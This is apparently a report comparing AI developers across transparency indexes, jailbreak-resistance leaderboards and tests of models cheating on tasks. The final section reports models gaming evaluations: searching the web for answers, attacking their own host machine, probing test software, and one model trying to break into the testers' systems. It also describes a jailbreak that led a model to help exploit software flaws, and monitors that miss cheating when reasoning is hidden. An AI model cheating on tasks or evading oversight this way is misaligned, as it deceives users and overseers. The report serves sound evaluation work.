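Wan and colleagues give two 2025 scores for Anthropic (46 and 43) and for Meta (31 and 28). The table uses the higher scores, which reproduce the published average of 40.69 for all 13 companies in that edition. The six companies rank in the same order either way.

| Step | Pairs that kept their order | Rho |
|---|---|---|
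| 2023 to 2024 | 9 of 15 (60%) | 0.26 |
| 2024 to 2025 | 9 of 15 (60%) | 0.26 |
| 2023 to 2025 | 3 of 15 (20%) | −0.66 |

Neither step preserved the order much better than chance. If the second order were random, at least nine of the fifteen pairs would still match about 36% of the time. Over the whole span, twelve pairs reversed, because the two steps changed different pairs. In the first step, AI21 Labs passed four companies and Anthropic passed OpenAI and Google. In the second, Meta fell behind four companies and OpenAI fell behind Google and Amazon. In the three pairs that didn't change, Google, Anthropic and AI21 Labs each stayed ahead of Amazon.

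Small scoring errors can't explain these reversals. Eight of the fifteen pairs of companies were at least ten points apart in both 2023 and 2025, and seven of those eight switched order. Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic ranked in the opposite order in 2025 from 2023. But six companies are too few to show that a high score makes a later fall likely, since a random ranking would keep three or fewer pairs in the same order about 7% of the time. It is safer to conclude that a company's 2023 rank didn't help predict its 2025 rank.

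Ranks were slightly more stable in a larger group. Nine companies appear in both the 2024 and 2025 editions: the six in the table plus IBM, Mistral, and Writer, which sells AI to businesses. Of their 36 pairs, 23 (64%) kept their order, and rho was 0.4. IBM's score rose from 64 to 95 and Writer's from 56 to 72, while Mistral's fell from 55 to 18.

### The first step had few new models

For the 2023 edition, the researchers searched for information that companies had already made public. For 2024, they kept the same 100 indicators but asked each company to fill in a report, which could include unpublished information. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index after 6 months* (2024) explains that each company chose its flagship model and could contest its scores before publication.

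Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2025) report in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that the average score rose from 37 to 58, and that companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. All eight companies that took part in both editions improved their scores, according to Stanford CRFM (2024).

Meta, OpenAI and AI21 Labs submitted the same models that the team had scored seven months earlier. AI21 Labs still gained 50 points and went from fifth to first. Roughly half of its 75 points came from information it first disclosed in its report. Meta also filled in a report but gained only six points, and OpenAI gained one.

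These disclosures were real and are now public, but some were easy to make. Several companies, for example, stated that they had not used human workers to create training data. The first step mostly shows how willing each company was to answer a questionnaire, so it is weak evidence about whether transparency carries over to a new model.

Some of the 2023 scores may also have been too low because the researchers missed relevant material. In 2025 the team had an AI agent repeat its searches for six companies. The agent found relevant material that people had overlooked on an average of 13 indicators per company, although on eight it missed material that people had found. The researchers had no agent in 2023, and nobody knows which companies lost the most points as a result.

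### The second step had new questions

By the 2025 edition, all six companies had replaced the models they submitted in 2024, so comparing these two editions is a better test. But the team had also rewritten the index, leaving only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged. Another 55 were new, and the other 36 came from changing, splitting or merging old ones.

Many of the new versions are stricter. A company could once earn a point for describing its model's abilities in terms as vague as "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have. To get credit for letting outsiders repeat an evaluation, it has to publish the code and prompts. The fall in the average from 58 to 41 therefore doesn't mean that companies became that much more secretive.

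The new questions could still have changed the order if they suited some companies better than others. A new group of seven indicators on monitoring after release, such as rewards for finding flaws and reports of security incidents, may be one example. Meta satisfied two of these, while OpenAI and AI21 Labs satisfied five each. Even with all seven, Meta would have scored 36, one point more than OpenAI and behind the other four. OpenAI did comparatively well on these indicators, so they didn't cause its fall.

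The team also changed how it collected evidence, because fewer companies cooperated. In 2024, 14 of the 19 companies it contacted submitted reports, but in 2025 only seven of 23 did. Microsoft, which had taken part the year before, declined, and Stability AI didn't reply. The team itself wrote reports for six important companies that hadn't submitted one, including Anthropic, Mistral and xAI.

The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and the other six averaged 25. Part of this gap may be a real difference in openness. Wan and colleagues compared the two groups on six indicators for which the evidence has to be public already, such as whether a company has released its model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Companies that wrote their own reports satisfied 4.6 of these on average, and the others satisfied 3.5. This gap is proportionally much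 smaller than the gap in overall scores, so the companies that didn't submit reports probably lowered their scores on other indicators by not doing so.

This could account for some of Mistral's 37-point fall, but it doesn't explain what happened to Meta and OpenAI, which both submitted reports. Anthropic came second among the six even though the team had to compile its report. Anthropic's staff discussed the draft with the team at length, which may have recovered some of the missing points. Anthropic would have needed more than 20 extra points to pass AI21 Labs, so submitting its own report would probably not have changed its rank.

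### What companies stopped disclosing

Wan and colleagues give several examples of companies withholding facts they had disclosed in the previous edition, which is the clearest evidence of real change.

| Company | Disclosed in 2024 | Position in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft Azure supplied its computing power | Named no supplier |
| Meta | It trained on 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips | Gave the type of chip and total hours, but not the number of chips |
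| AI21 Labs | It trained on 1.2 trillion tokens (pieces of text) | Gave no figure |
| Amazon | It would announce new versions and give customers time to switch | Had no public policy on versions, only a label for each model's stage of life |
| Mistral | The weights of its flagship, Mistral 7B | Chose a flagship with closed weights, Medium 3 |

Meta lost points on much more than chips. Its technical report on Llama 2 described the kinds of request it considered risky, including help with crimes, hateful content and unqualified medical or legal advice. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4 and didn't disclose this information elsewhere. It also stopped describing the stages of training, each stage's objective and the instructions it gave to people who write training data. Much of its high score in 2023 and 2024 therefore depended on how thoroughly it had documented one model.

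OpenAI explained in its documentation for GPT-4 how reviewers and automated systems looked for misuse, and how it warned, suspended or banned the people responsible. It wrote much less about enforcement in the equivalent document for o3, mentioning, for example, that the model could refuse to use an image tool when a request might break the rules.

These losses are real, but they don't explain the whole order. AI21 Labs also stopped disclosing the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model, yet it stayed in first place. The index team publishes its score for every indicator, so anyone can rank the six companies again on the nine that never changed. But nine indicators are too few to separate six companies reliably, so most of the evidence for a change in rank must come from indicators that the team revised.

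### Disclosure about risks

A hospital choosing a model may not care how much the model cost to train. The indicators on risks and built-in safeguards are closer to what the hospital needs, and readers can use the published percentages to count them separately. The index had 12 such indicators in 2023 and 10 in 2025.

| Company | Satisfied in 2023, of 12 | Satisfied in 2025, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
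| Meta | 7 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 7 | 7 |
| Google | 4 | 3 |
| Anthropic | 4 | 7 |
| AI21 Labs | 2 | 6 |
| Amazon | 1 | 5 |

OpenAI shared first place on these indicators in both years, although it fell from second to fifth in the overall ranking. Its low overall score in 2025 came largely from secrecy about how it builds its models. It met only one of the 12 indicators on acquiring data and none of those on computing power, the properties of its data or the basic design of the model. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, IBM and AI21 Labs were the only companies of the 13 that both tested for risks before release and published the results at release.

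Of the twelve pairs of companies whose totals weren't tied in either year, six kept their order. That is what chance would give, but it is much better than three of fifteen. Meta accounts for four of the six reversals, and without it, six of eight pairs kept their order. The numbers are small, and the team rewrote these indicators too, so this doesn't prove that disclosure about risks lasts. It does show that the overall reversal is a poor guide to what a company will publish about the safety of its next model. OpenAI, for example, fell to fifth overall but published more about risks than Google and Amazon.

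### Are the scores a matter of company priorities?

Wan and colleagues argue that the scores depend mostly on how much each company cares about transparency, and less on industry-wide pressures. They point out that IBM satisfied all 34 upstream indicators, while Mistral and the image company Midjourney satisfied none. IBM could not have published so much if copyright lawsuits and fear of competitors forced every company into secrecy, and no company could have scored zero if customers or governments insisted on openness.

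The range of scores shows that companies can choose how transparent to be, but the changes over time show that those choices may not last. Meta's score fell by almost half in a year and a half, even though it was still releasing its models' weights. AI21 Labs tripled its score in seven months. If the scores measure priorities, those priorities can change from one edition to the next, so a buyer can't treat them as fixed.

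Pressure from business customers also seems to matter. The three highest scorers in 2025 all sell mainly to businesses, which take on some of the risk when they build a model into their own products and so have reason to ask questions about it. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, compared with 30 for the seven that serve both businesses and consumers. Amazon is one of the four and scored only 39, so customer pressure can't be the whole explanation.

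The companies' own reasons for not disclosing information also often concern competition. Anthropic used the same sentence about competitive advantage and intellectual property for 27 indicators. Google acknowledged that it did not publicly disclose information on 30 indicators, and in some cases gave a more specific reason, such as the risk of attackers tampering with its training data or rivals working out its methods.

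Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which are among the largest developers, all had middling scores in 2025. All five belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body concerned with AI safety. Wan and colleagues also suggest that such companies want to avoid a low rank but have little to gain from a high one.

The history of the scores partly supports this. The gap between the highest and lowest of these five companies shrank from 42 points in 2023 to 19 in 2024 and 15 in 2025, as Amazon moved up from last place and Meta dropped from first. OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures have become especially similar, with the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators in 2025. Anthropic satisfied all but two of the indicators that OpenAI did, plus 13 more. Wan and colleagues know of no evidence that the Forum coordinates its members' disclosures.

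But the five companies are in the middle partly because of which other companies the index scored. The four lowest scorers in 2025 were Alibaba, Mistral, Midjourney and xAI, and none of them had submitted a report. Among the seven companies that did, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta took the last four places. In 2024, when every company submitted its own report, the five also tended to score low, though less clearly. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon were below the average, and Meta was only two points above it. In 2025 the five were not quite in the exact middle, where Wan and colleagues place them, because DeepSeek scored one point more than Meta, which came ninth of 13.

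A large company may avoid a bad result by submitting a report, in which case the researchers could still be right about the motive. The scores alone aren't enough to tell, but they do show that a large developer's rank depends heavily on how many smaller companies choose to take part.

No 2026 edition had appeared by early December 2026, so the latest scores describe the flagship models of May 2025, such as o3 and Claude 4, which OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced several times. Wan and colleagues expect the next edition to find more disclosure about training data, because the EU's AI Act now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, with penalties from August 2026. If every company complies, they will all score the same on the indicators this requirement covers, and their ranking will depend more on what they publish voluntarily.

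## Resistance to jailbreaks across successive models

The AI Safety Index and the Foundation Model Transparency Index mostly grade what companies publish. Jailbreak tests grade how a model responds to an attacker, so a company can't raise its score by writing a better policy. In the longest series of these tests, Anthropic has ranked first in every monthly table, and the order of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI changed only at the bottom between October 2025 and August 2026. But other developers' scores have varied so much that a good result in one month was weak evidence about a developer's next model, and sometimes about the same model a month later.

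### F5's monthly scores

F5, a network security company, ranks AI models each month on its Comprehensive AI Security Index, or CASI. F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026) collects these rankings from May 2025 to August 2026. A high score means a model resisted most of the attacks, and the best models score in the high 90s. The attacks keep changing. F5's *Introducing the CASI Leaderboards* reports more than 10,000 new attack prompts a month, and one new batch in August 2025 lowered the average score by 12.5%.

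F5 sells AI Guardrails, which companies put around a model to block harmful inputs and outputs, and AI Red Team, the attack software behind the ranking. It therefore gains if buyers think models need extra protection. This could make its scores too harsh overall, but it gives F5 no obvious reason to favour one developer over another.

The next table tracks the leading model that F5 scored from each of four developers. A dash means F5 gave no figure, because its tables list only ten models a month and its commentary mentions only a few of the others.

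| Month | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sonnet 4, 94.19 | GPT-5, 78.96 | Earlier Gemini models, low 40s | Grok 4, 76.06 |
| December 2025 | Opus 4.5, 97.81 | GPT-5.1, 80.32 | Gemini 3, about 50 | – |
| January 2026 | Opus 4.5, 97.86 | GPT-5.2, 92.63 | – | – |
| March 2026 | Opus 4.6, 96.61 | GPT-5.2, 92.58 | Gemini 3 Pro, 64.44 | – |
| April 2026 | Opus 4.6, 96.71 | GPT-5.4, 94.36 | – | Grok 4.20, 89.61 |
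| May 2026 | Opus 4.6, 95.93 | GPT-5.4, 95.42 | – | Grok 4.20, 68.64 |
| June 2026 | Opus 4.8, 91.62 | GPT-5.5, 65.35 | – | – |
| July 2026 | Opus 4.8, 89.67 | GPT-5.5, 78.47 | – | Grok 4.3, 16.25 |
| August 2026 | Fable 5, 98.01 | GPT-5.6 Terra, 90.56 | Between 45.20 and 89.79 | Grok 4.5, 45.20 |

February 2026 is missing because F5's table for that month is a copy of April's. In August F5 tested GPT-5.6 Terra but not OpenAI's flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol. It gave no August score for Google. Grok 4.5 came last overall and the model in tenth place scored 89.79, so Google's models must have scored between those two.

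In October 2025 the order was Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Google. In August 2026 it was the same except that Google and xAI had swapped places. Five of the six pairs of developers (83%) kept their order, and Spearman's rho was 0.8. Four developers are too few to rule out luck, since a random order would match at least this well one time in six.

F5's figures also allow a comparison of five developers between May and August 2026, using exact scores for both months.

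| Developer | May 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.6, 95.93 | Fable 5, 98.01 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4, 95.42 | GPT-5.6 Terra, 90.56 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.5-397B, 92.37 | Qwen3.5-397B, 93.18 |
| xAI | Grok 4.20, 68.64 | Grok 4.5, 45.20 |
| MiniMax | M2.5, 57.09 | M3, 89.79 |

Eight of the ten pairs kept their order, and rho was again 0.8. A random order would keep eight or more pairs about 12% of the time. Alibaba passed OpenAI without releasing a new flagship, and MiniMax passed xAI by gaining 33 points with a new model. OpenAI's third place is uncertain, because GPT-5.6 Terra scored less than a point higher than MiniMax's M3.

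These ranks apply only to the developers' larger models. In F5 Labs' *The Small Model Cliff* (2026), the two smallest versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 scored below 2, while the largest scored 92.37. A company that chose Qwen because of the largest version's score, then installed the smallest on a phone, would have got a model that refused almost nothing.

### Steady at the top, unsteady below

Anthropic has the steadiest record in the series, with its models in first place in all 15 usable monthly tables. Seven different Claude models held that place. Anthropic's flagship was sometimes only just ahead of OpenAI's, as in May 2026, when Opus 4.6 led GPT-5.4 by half a point. Not every new Claude model improved on the last. In May 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 88.11, almost seven points below the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and F5 warned customers to test again before upgrading.

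OpenAI's scores have gone up and down. GPT-5.1 scored about four points below GPT-5 in the December 2025 table. GPT-5.2 then scored 11 points above GPT-5.1, and GPT-5.4 reached 95.42 by May 2026. GPT-5.5 entered the table in June at 65.35, 30 points below GPT-5.4. A harder set of attacks probably explains part of the drop, since GPT-5.4 Nano lost 17 points that month and GPT-5.4 Mini lost 4. Even allowing for that, GPT-5.5 was clearly weaker on this test than GPT-5.4.

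GPT-5.5 recovered 13 points in July, while GPT-5.4 Nano gained only 1. F5's capability figure for GPT-5.5 also rose, from 38.4% to 50.4%, although the figures for the other models on both tables fell. F5 may therefore have tested GPT-5.5 with different settings in the two months. If so, the fall in June is a less reliable sign of how the model behaved for ordinary users.

xAI's scores are the hardest to follow. Grok 4 scored 3.32 in August 2025, the lowest F5 had recorded at the time, and 76.06 two months later. Grok 4.20 scored 89.61 in April 2026, and F5 said it couldn't tell whether this was a permanent change in behaviour or the effect of rewritten instructions from xAI that might change again. The score fell by 21 points the next month. F5 Labs' *Adversarial Tales* (2026) then gave Grok 4.3 a score of 16.25 in July, the lowest of any current flagship. A buyer who chose xAI in April because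 Grok was only five points behind GPT-5.4 would have been badly misled about the next release.

### The same models, one month apart

Some of this movement comes from the test rather than the models. The clearest way to see how much is to check whether models that appear in two consecutive tables keep their order, since those models are the same in both.

| Step in 2026 | Models in both tables | Pairs that kept their order |
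|---|---|---|
| April to May | 6 | 14 of 15 |
| May to June | 7 | 15 of 21 |
| June to July | 6 | 14 of 15 |
| July to August | 6 | 14 of 15 |

In total, 57 of 66 pairs (86%) kept their order, only slightly more than the 80% and 83% for developers that had mostly released new models. On F5's test, then, a new generation of models may change the order only slightly more than a new month's attacks do. The comparison is rough because it covers shorter periods and leaves out any model that fell out of the top ten, such as Grok 4.20 in May.

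From May to June, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed first and second of the seven models. But among the other five, all from OpenAI and Alibaba, only four of ten pairs kept their order, fewer than expected by chance. Those five had been within about five points of one another in May, so their order then meant very little.

The scores change even more than the order of the models. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 93.08 in July 2026 and 97.62 in August. All six models in both tables gained between 4.5 and 15.6 points. One of them, Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra, is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and run a fixed copy. It gained 11 points, so the August attacks were probably easier. Fable 5's 98.01 in August therefore can't be compared directly with Opus 4.8's 89.67 in July. Two Claude models that had not been replaced each gained almost five points over the same month, which is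 more than half the difference between those two scores.

The ranking can also depend on the kind of attack. F5's other leaderboard, the Agentic Resistance Score, covers attacks that take many steps. Claude Sonnet 5 led it in July 2026 with 98.26, but in August OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 Mini came first and Sonnet 5 was not in the top ten. F5 doesn't explain the change. In *Proprietary Problems*, a Cisco study, Conley and Chang (2026) tested closed models with single messages and with longer conversations. The combined results ranked the models differently from either test alone.

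Two academic studies that F5 summarised differ on how Anthropic's models compare with others. One tried a single kind of attack on 26 models from nine developers. It succeeded 47.5% of the time against Anthropic's models, the lowest rate, and 91% of the time against Alibaba's and Meta's. The other study targeted models' moral judgement instead of their refusals. Its attack succeeded 89.2% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4, but only 56.7% of the time against the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. F5 Labs (2026) reports the researchers' explanation that larger models follow instructions more closely, including an attacker's. Claude Sonnet 4 was vulnerable to this attack even though it had led F5's main ranking for five months in 2025.

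### What it costs to break a flagship

FAR.AI, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, measures the same weakness in dollars. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how the group's researchers broke known jailbreaks into parts and built software that recombines them automatically. They sent several hundred thousand prompts to four flagship models under identical conditions. An attack counted as a "universal jailbreak" if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field, such as chemical weapons or hacking. They then estimated how much an attacker using their software would have to spend to find one.

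| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; probably more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably more than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for every field tested; $24 for hacking alone |

This method is better than F5's for comparing developers in one respect. A percentage can make two models look close when one is far easier for a determined person to break, while the cost of a successful attack shows who could afford it. The figures assume an attacker with little skill, and for some models an expert found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. They also measure only the difficulty of finding a jailbreak, and once someone publishes one, others can use it for almost nothing.

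FAR.AI published these results in July 2026, between F5's July and August tables. They don't show whether Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol ranks higher, but the other five pairs of developers are in the same order as in F5's August scores. Because the two testers used different attacks and measures, this agreement makes it less likely that F5's broad order is an artifact of its method.

FAR.AI plans to add models as they ship, which will eventually show whether a developer's next flagship is as hard to break as its last. A single round of testing can't show that, but it gives reasons to expect either outcome. FAR.AI attributes the strongest safeguards to more than a year of steady work on several layers of defence, and a developer can carry that work over to its next model. But every weakness FAR.AI found belonged to a known type of attack with a known defence, so Google or xAI could catch up without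 a scientific breakthrough.

Weaknesses can pass from one model to the next. FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro in May 2026, and *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that attackers with little skill succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every field. A public jailbreak that people had already used on DeepSeek's previous model also worked on the new one without changes.

Weaker evidence suggests that a lead in refusing weapons requests lasts. *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* compared ten commercial models on requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Attacks succeeded 2% of the time against Claude Opus 4 and 96% of the time against Mistral Small. Anthropic therefore ranked first in that study, and it ranked joint first in FAR.AI's study several generations later. The two studies used different attacks and tested models from mostly different developers, so their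 results support the idea that Anthropic's lead persists but can't be used to quantify it.

### Gray Swan's tests and Gemini 4

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers the newest models. By early December 2026, Gray Swan had scored 54 models on two benchmarks, one for help with chemical weapons and the other for help with biological weapons. Both include attacks in a single message and attacks spread over a conversation. The company keeps the test items private because a developer could otherwise train on them, deliberately or not, and get a better score without making the model safer.

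The attacks come from Gray Swan's public competitions, which have tested 147 models since September 2024 and paid out more than a million dollars in prizes. Because the models are anonymous, a company's reputation can't affect how hard participants try.

The break rates below give the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

| Model | Date of report | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 17 November 2026 | 1.4% | 2.9% |
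| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 17 November 2026 | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google DeepMind) | 18 November 2026 | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Gemini 4 did not close the gap with OpenAI. A jailbreak attempt was about four times as likely to succeed against Gemini 4 Neon as against GPT-6.2 Astra on chemical weapons, and about twice as likely on biological weapons. Gemini 4 Neon also did worse than GPT-6.2 Sol on both. Attackers can try repeatedly, so small success rates per attempt can understate the difference. If attempts were independent, at least one of 20 attempts on chemical weapons would succeed 69% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon and 25% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. Real attempts aren't independent, since people learn from failure and some requests are harder than others, so these figures only illustrate the scale.

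Google may still have narrowed the gap with OpenAI. Checking this would require comparing Gemini 3 with the GPT models of its time on Gray Swan's own benchmarks, because F5's scores and FAR.AI's dollar estimates can't be converted into break rates. F5's figures for the previous generation suggest slow progress at best. Both developers improved, so the gap shrank only from about 30 points in December 2025 to 28 in March 2026.

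Google has trailed OpenAI on other tests too. *A Safety Report*, which tested models that accept both text and images, found that GPT-5.2 responded safely 97.24% of the time under attack. Gemini 3 Pro's rate dropped to about 60% on one jailbreak benchmark. OpenAI has led Google with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tests by four groups. This is the best evidence so far that a safety gap between two developers can last for several model generations, although the groups used different attacks and no single test covers the whole period.

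Developers below the top of the rankings can place very differently from one test to the next. In Gray Swan's November 2026 competition, which covered 24 models, attack success rates ranged from 0.3% per attempt for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Three months earlier, Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra had been the top non-Anthropic model in F5's ranking. These are different products and different tests, so Nvidia's safeguards did not necessarily get worse, but a buyer who relied on the Nemotron name would not have expected the later result.

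Gray Swan has ties to the companies it ranks. Its *Stay Ahead of AI Threats* lists nine Anthropic system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, as drawing on Gray Swan's research. Its *Latest News* announced in October 2026 that leading AI labs were helping to offer the prizes for a $300,000 competition. Private test items and anonymous models make it harder for such ties to influence a score directly. But a developer that regularly hires Gray Swan may be better prepared for the kind of attack Gray Swan collects, and could keep a high rank on its tests partly for that reason.

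### Counting refusals of harmless requests

The Artificial Analysis Safety Index, launched on 1 December 2026, tests models on both harmful and harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would be very hard to jailbreak but useless. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) explains that the index combines five evaluations, four of them public and one by Artificial Analysis itself. The index pairs harmful requests with harmless ones on the same subject. The score is a weighted average of the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless ones that it answers, with more weight on the refusals.

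This scoring can reverse the order of two developers if one is secure mainly because its models refuse a lot. Suppose refusals count twice as much as helpful answers in a weighted average. A model that refuses 98% of harmful requests but answers only 80% of harmless ones would score 92, while a model that refuses 94% and answers 95% would score 94.3. These figures are invented, but the gap in refusals is about the same size as many of the gaps near the top of F5's table.

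Whether the real order changes depends on how differently developers treat harmless requests. Closely matched developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI could swap places over a modest difference. A developer as far behind as xAI was in FAR.AI's test would overtake its rivals only if they refused a great many harmless questions. The first edition of the index can't show whether either order lasts, because there is no earlier edition to compare it with.

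For the index, Artificial Analysis also tests closed models through the developer's own service, including any filters the developer has added, but runs open-weight models itself without a separate safety filter, because an attacker could do the same. This realistically measures what an attacker faces, but it means that a closed developer's rank depends partly on filters it can change at any time, whereas an open-weight developer can't recall the weights it has released. Nvidia and Microsoft, which both release models, helped write the list of risks that accompanies the index.

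### When safeguards change and the name does not

Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 shows how quickly a closed model's safeguards can change. The Amazon jailbreak had got the model to identify a few known software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. In response, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign staff, from using the model. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it shut the model down for everyone.

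The safeguard Anthropic added before restoring access on 1 July is a classifier, a separate program that detects requests of this kind and passes them to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of tests, but admits that it also stops some legitimate programming requests. The new version could therefore score lower on an index that penalises needless refusals because of the same change that made it safer on a jailbreak test.

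F5's August score of 98.01 is for the revised Fable 5. FAR.AI published its result four weeks after the model came back, so it probably tested the revised version too. Neither result measures how well the June version resisted attack, although both appear under the same model name. The classifier mainly targeted hacking, so the change may have made little difference to requests about chemical or biological weapons.

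The suspension doesn't prove that Fable 5 was weaker than its competitors in June. Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was narrow and gave attackers no more help than they could get from other public models. The US government accepted in its own filing that other models could find the same flaws. The Center for AI Safety reported that Anthropic, when it brought the model back, called for a shared industry framework for judging how serious a jailbreak is. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, to which Anthropic belongs, proposed one. It would grade a jailbreak by how much capability it gives an attacker, how widely it works and how easy it is to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). With such grades, a tester could distinguish a developer that has many minor breaks from one with a single dangerous break, which a simple success rate can't do.

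Other models have changed under a fixed name with much less publicity. Between February and May 2026, F5 Labs' scores for "Gemini 3 Pro preview" ranged over 55.7 points and those for the original GPT-5 over 29.9. The score for GPT-5.2 moved by only 1.6 points, and the scores for six Claude releases with a date in their names each moved by less than 2.5. F5 Labs attributes the large swings to developers updating models without changing their identifiers. It recommends giving more weight to a high score if the model has a dated version and several months of results. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 came from the same company, so stability depends on the release as well as the developer.

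Grok 4.3's score also jumped, from 16.25 in July 2026 to 70.28 in August. Easier attacks explain only part of this 54-point rise, since no model in both of F5's top-ten tables gained more than 16 points. F5 doesn't say whether xAI changed the model or F5 changed its testing method. On biological risks, SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found that models' scores could change from one day to the next, and took this as evidence that developers were adjusting their filters.

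A hospital that checks a model before signing a contract therefore needs to know which version the tester used and when. It also has to test the model again during the contract, because the developer can strengthen or weaken the filters without releasing anything new.

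## Cheating on tasks, from GPT-5.4 to GPT-6.2

Jailbreak tests measure how a model behaves when someone attacks it. A model can also cheat an honest user by reaching a task's goal through a forbidden or unintended shortcut, which many researchers call reward hacking. For example, someone who asks a model to make a program pass its tests may get back a program with the expected answers typed in, and may not notice.

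In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a comparison in which Anthropic's models cheated less often than OpenAI's. In December Gray Swan published one in which OpenAI's newest models cheated less often than Anthropic's. Both companies had replaced their flagship models several times between the two comparisons. The developers may have switched ranks, or the two tests may have measured different behaviors.

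### The British study

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes tests in which a model has to find a "flag", a string of letters and numbers hidden in a simulated computer environment. Finding it takes hacking, such as exploiting a security flaw, but each task has rules about what the model may attack. AISI counted a run as cheating if the model went outside the task's scope or broke its rules. Without being prompted to cheat, some models searched the web for solutions, some attacked the machine they were running on, and some probed the test software to see whether it would leak the answer.

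A language model read the reasoning and actions in each run and flagged attempts to cheat. The institute's researchers revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against cases of cheating they had identified by hand. It can still miss some attempts, so the rates are minimums.

The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives each model's cheating rate over 475 runs. The last column shows the standard error, the typical difference between a measured rate and the true rate due to chance.

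| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% | 1.6 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% | 1.5 points |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% | 1.5 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% | 1.3 points |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% | 1.2 points |

Both Claude models had lower rates than all three GPT models, but the smallest gap between a Claude model and a GPT model, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, is only 2.3 points. The standard error of a rate p measured over n runs is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. For GPT-5.5, this is the square root of 0.114 × 0.886/475, or about 1.5 points. The standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of the two models' squared standard errors, or 2.0 points. The gap is 1.2 times its standard error, and two models that cheat equally often would show a gap at least that large about one time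 in four.

In three of the six pairings of a GPT model with a Claude model, the cheating rates differ by more than two standard errors. These are GPT-5.4 with each Claude model, and GPT-5.6 Sol with Mythos Preview. The evidence for a difference between the companies is stronger than for most of the pairings. OpenAI's three models cheated in about 181 of 1,425 runs (12.7%), and Anthropic's two in about 80 of 950 (8.4%). That gap of 4.3 percentage points is more than three times its standard error. This calculation treats every run as independent. If the runs included repeated attempts at the same tasks, the true uncertainty is larger, because a model that cheats on a task once will probably cheat on it again.

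Models from the same developer cheated at similar rates. OpenAI's rates span 2.7 points and Anthropic's 1.3, and chance could produce either spread. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came out over four months in 2026. OpenAI's models kept cheating on this test through those two changes of flagship, and their rate did not clearly rise or fall.

AISI found no clear relationship between cheating and capability, and inferred that how a developer trains a model, including how it aligns the model with what people want, strongly affects how much the model cheats. If that is right, a developer's models should cheat at roughly the same rate while its training methods stay the same, and the developer could move several places in the ranking in a single release after changing them.

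The monitor did not have the same evidence for every model. The institute lacked full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Opus 4.7 adjusts how much reasoning it writes, and it rarely wrote any for the action that counted as cheating. Missing reasoning is more likely to make the monitor miss cheating than flag cheating that didn't happen, so the rates for all three models may be too low. But one of the two GPT models had the highest rate in the study, so the missing reasoning is unlikely to explain the order of the models' rates.

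When the researchers asked the models about suspicious or prohibited actions, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. In some runs, a model considered whether a step would be cheating and then took it anyway. The most extreme case occurred on a task that was impossible to solve because the institute had set it up incorrectly. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's test systems, and set off a security alert.

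An earlier test by CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards and testing, points weakly in the same direction. CAISI looked for models that had solved hacking challenges by finding the answer online. Across 40 challenges, it identified three cases for OpenAI's GPT-5 and one for OpenAI's o3. It found none for four Claude models, OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-4o, or the DeepSeek and Alibaba models it tested. The number of attempts varied between models, so these four cases can't support much of a ranking.

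### METR's trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol

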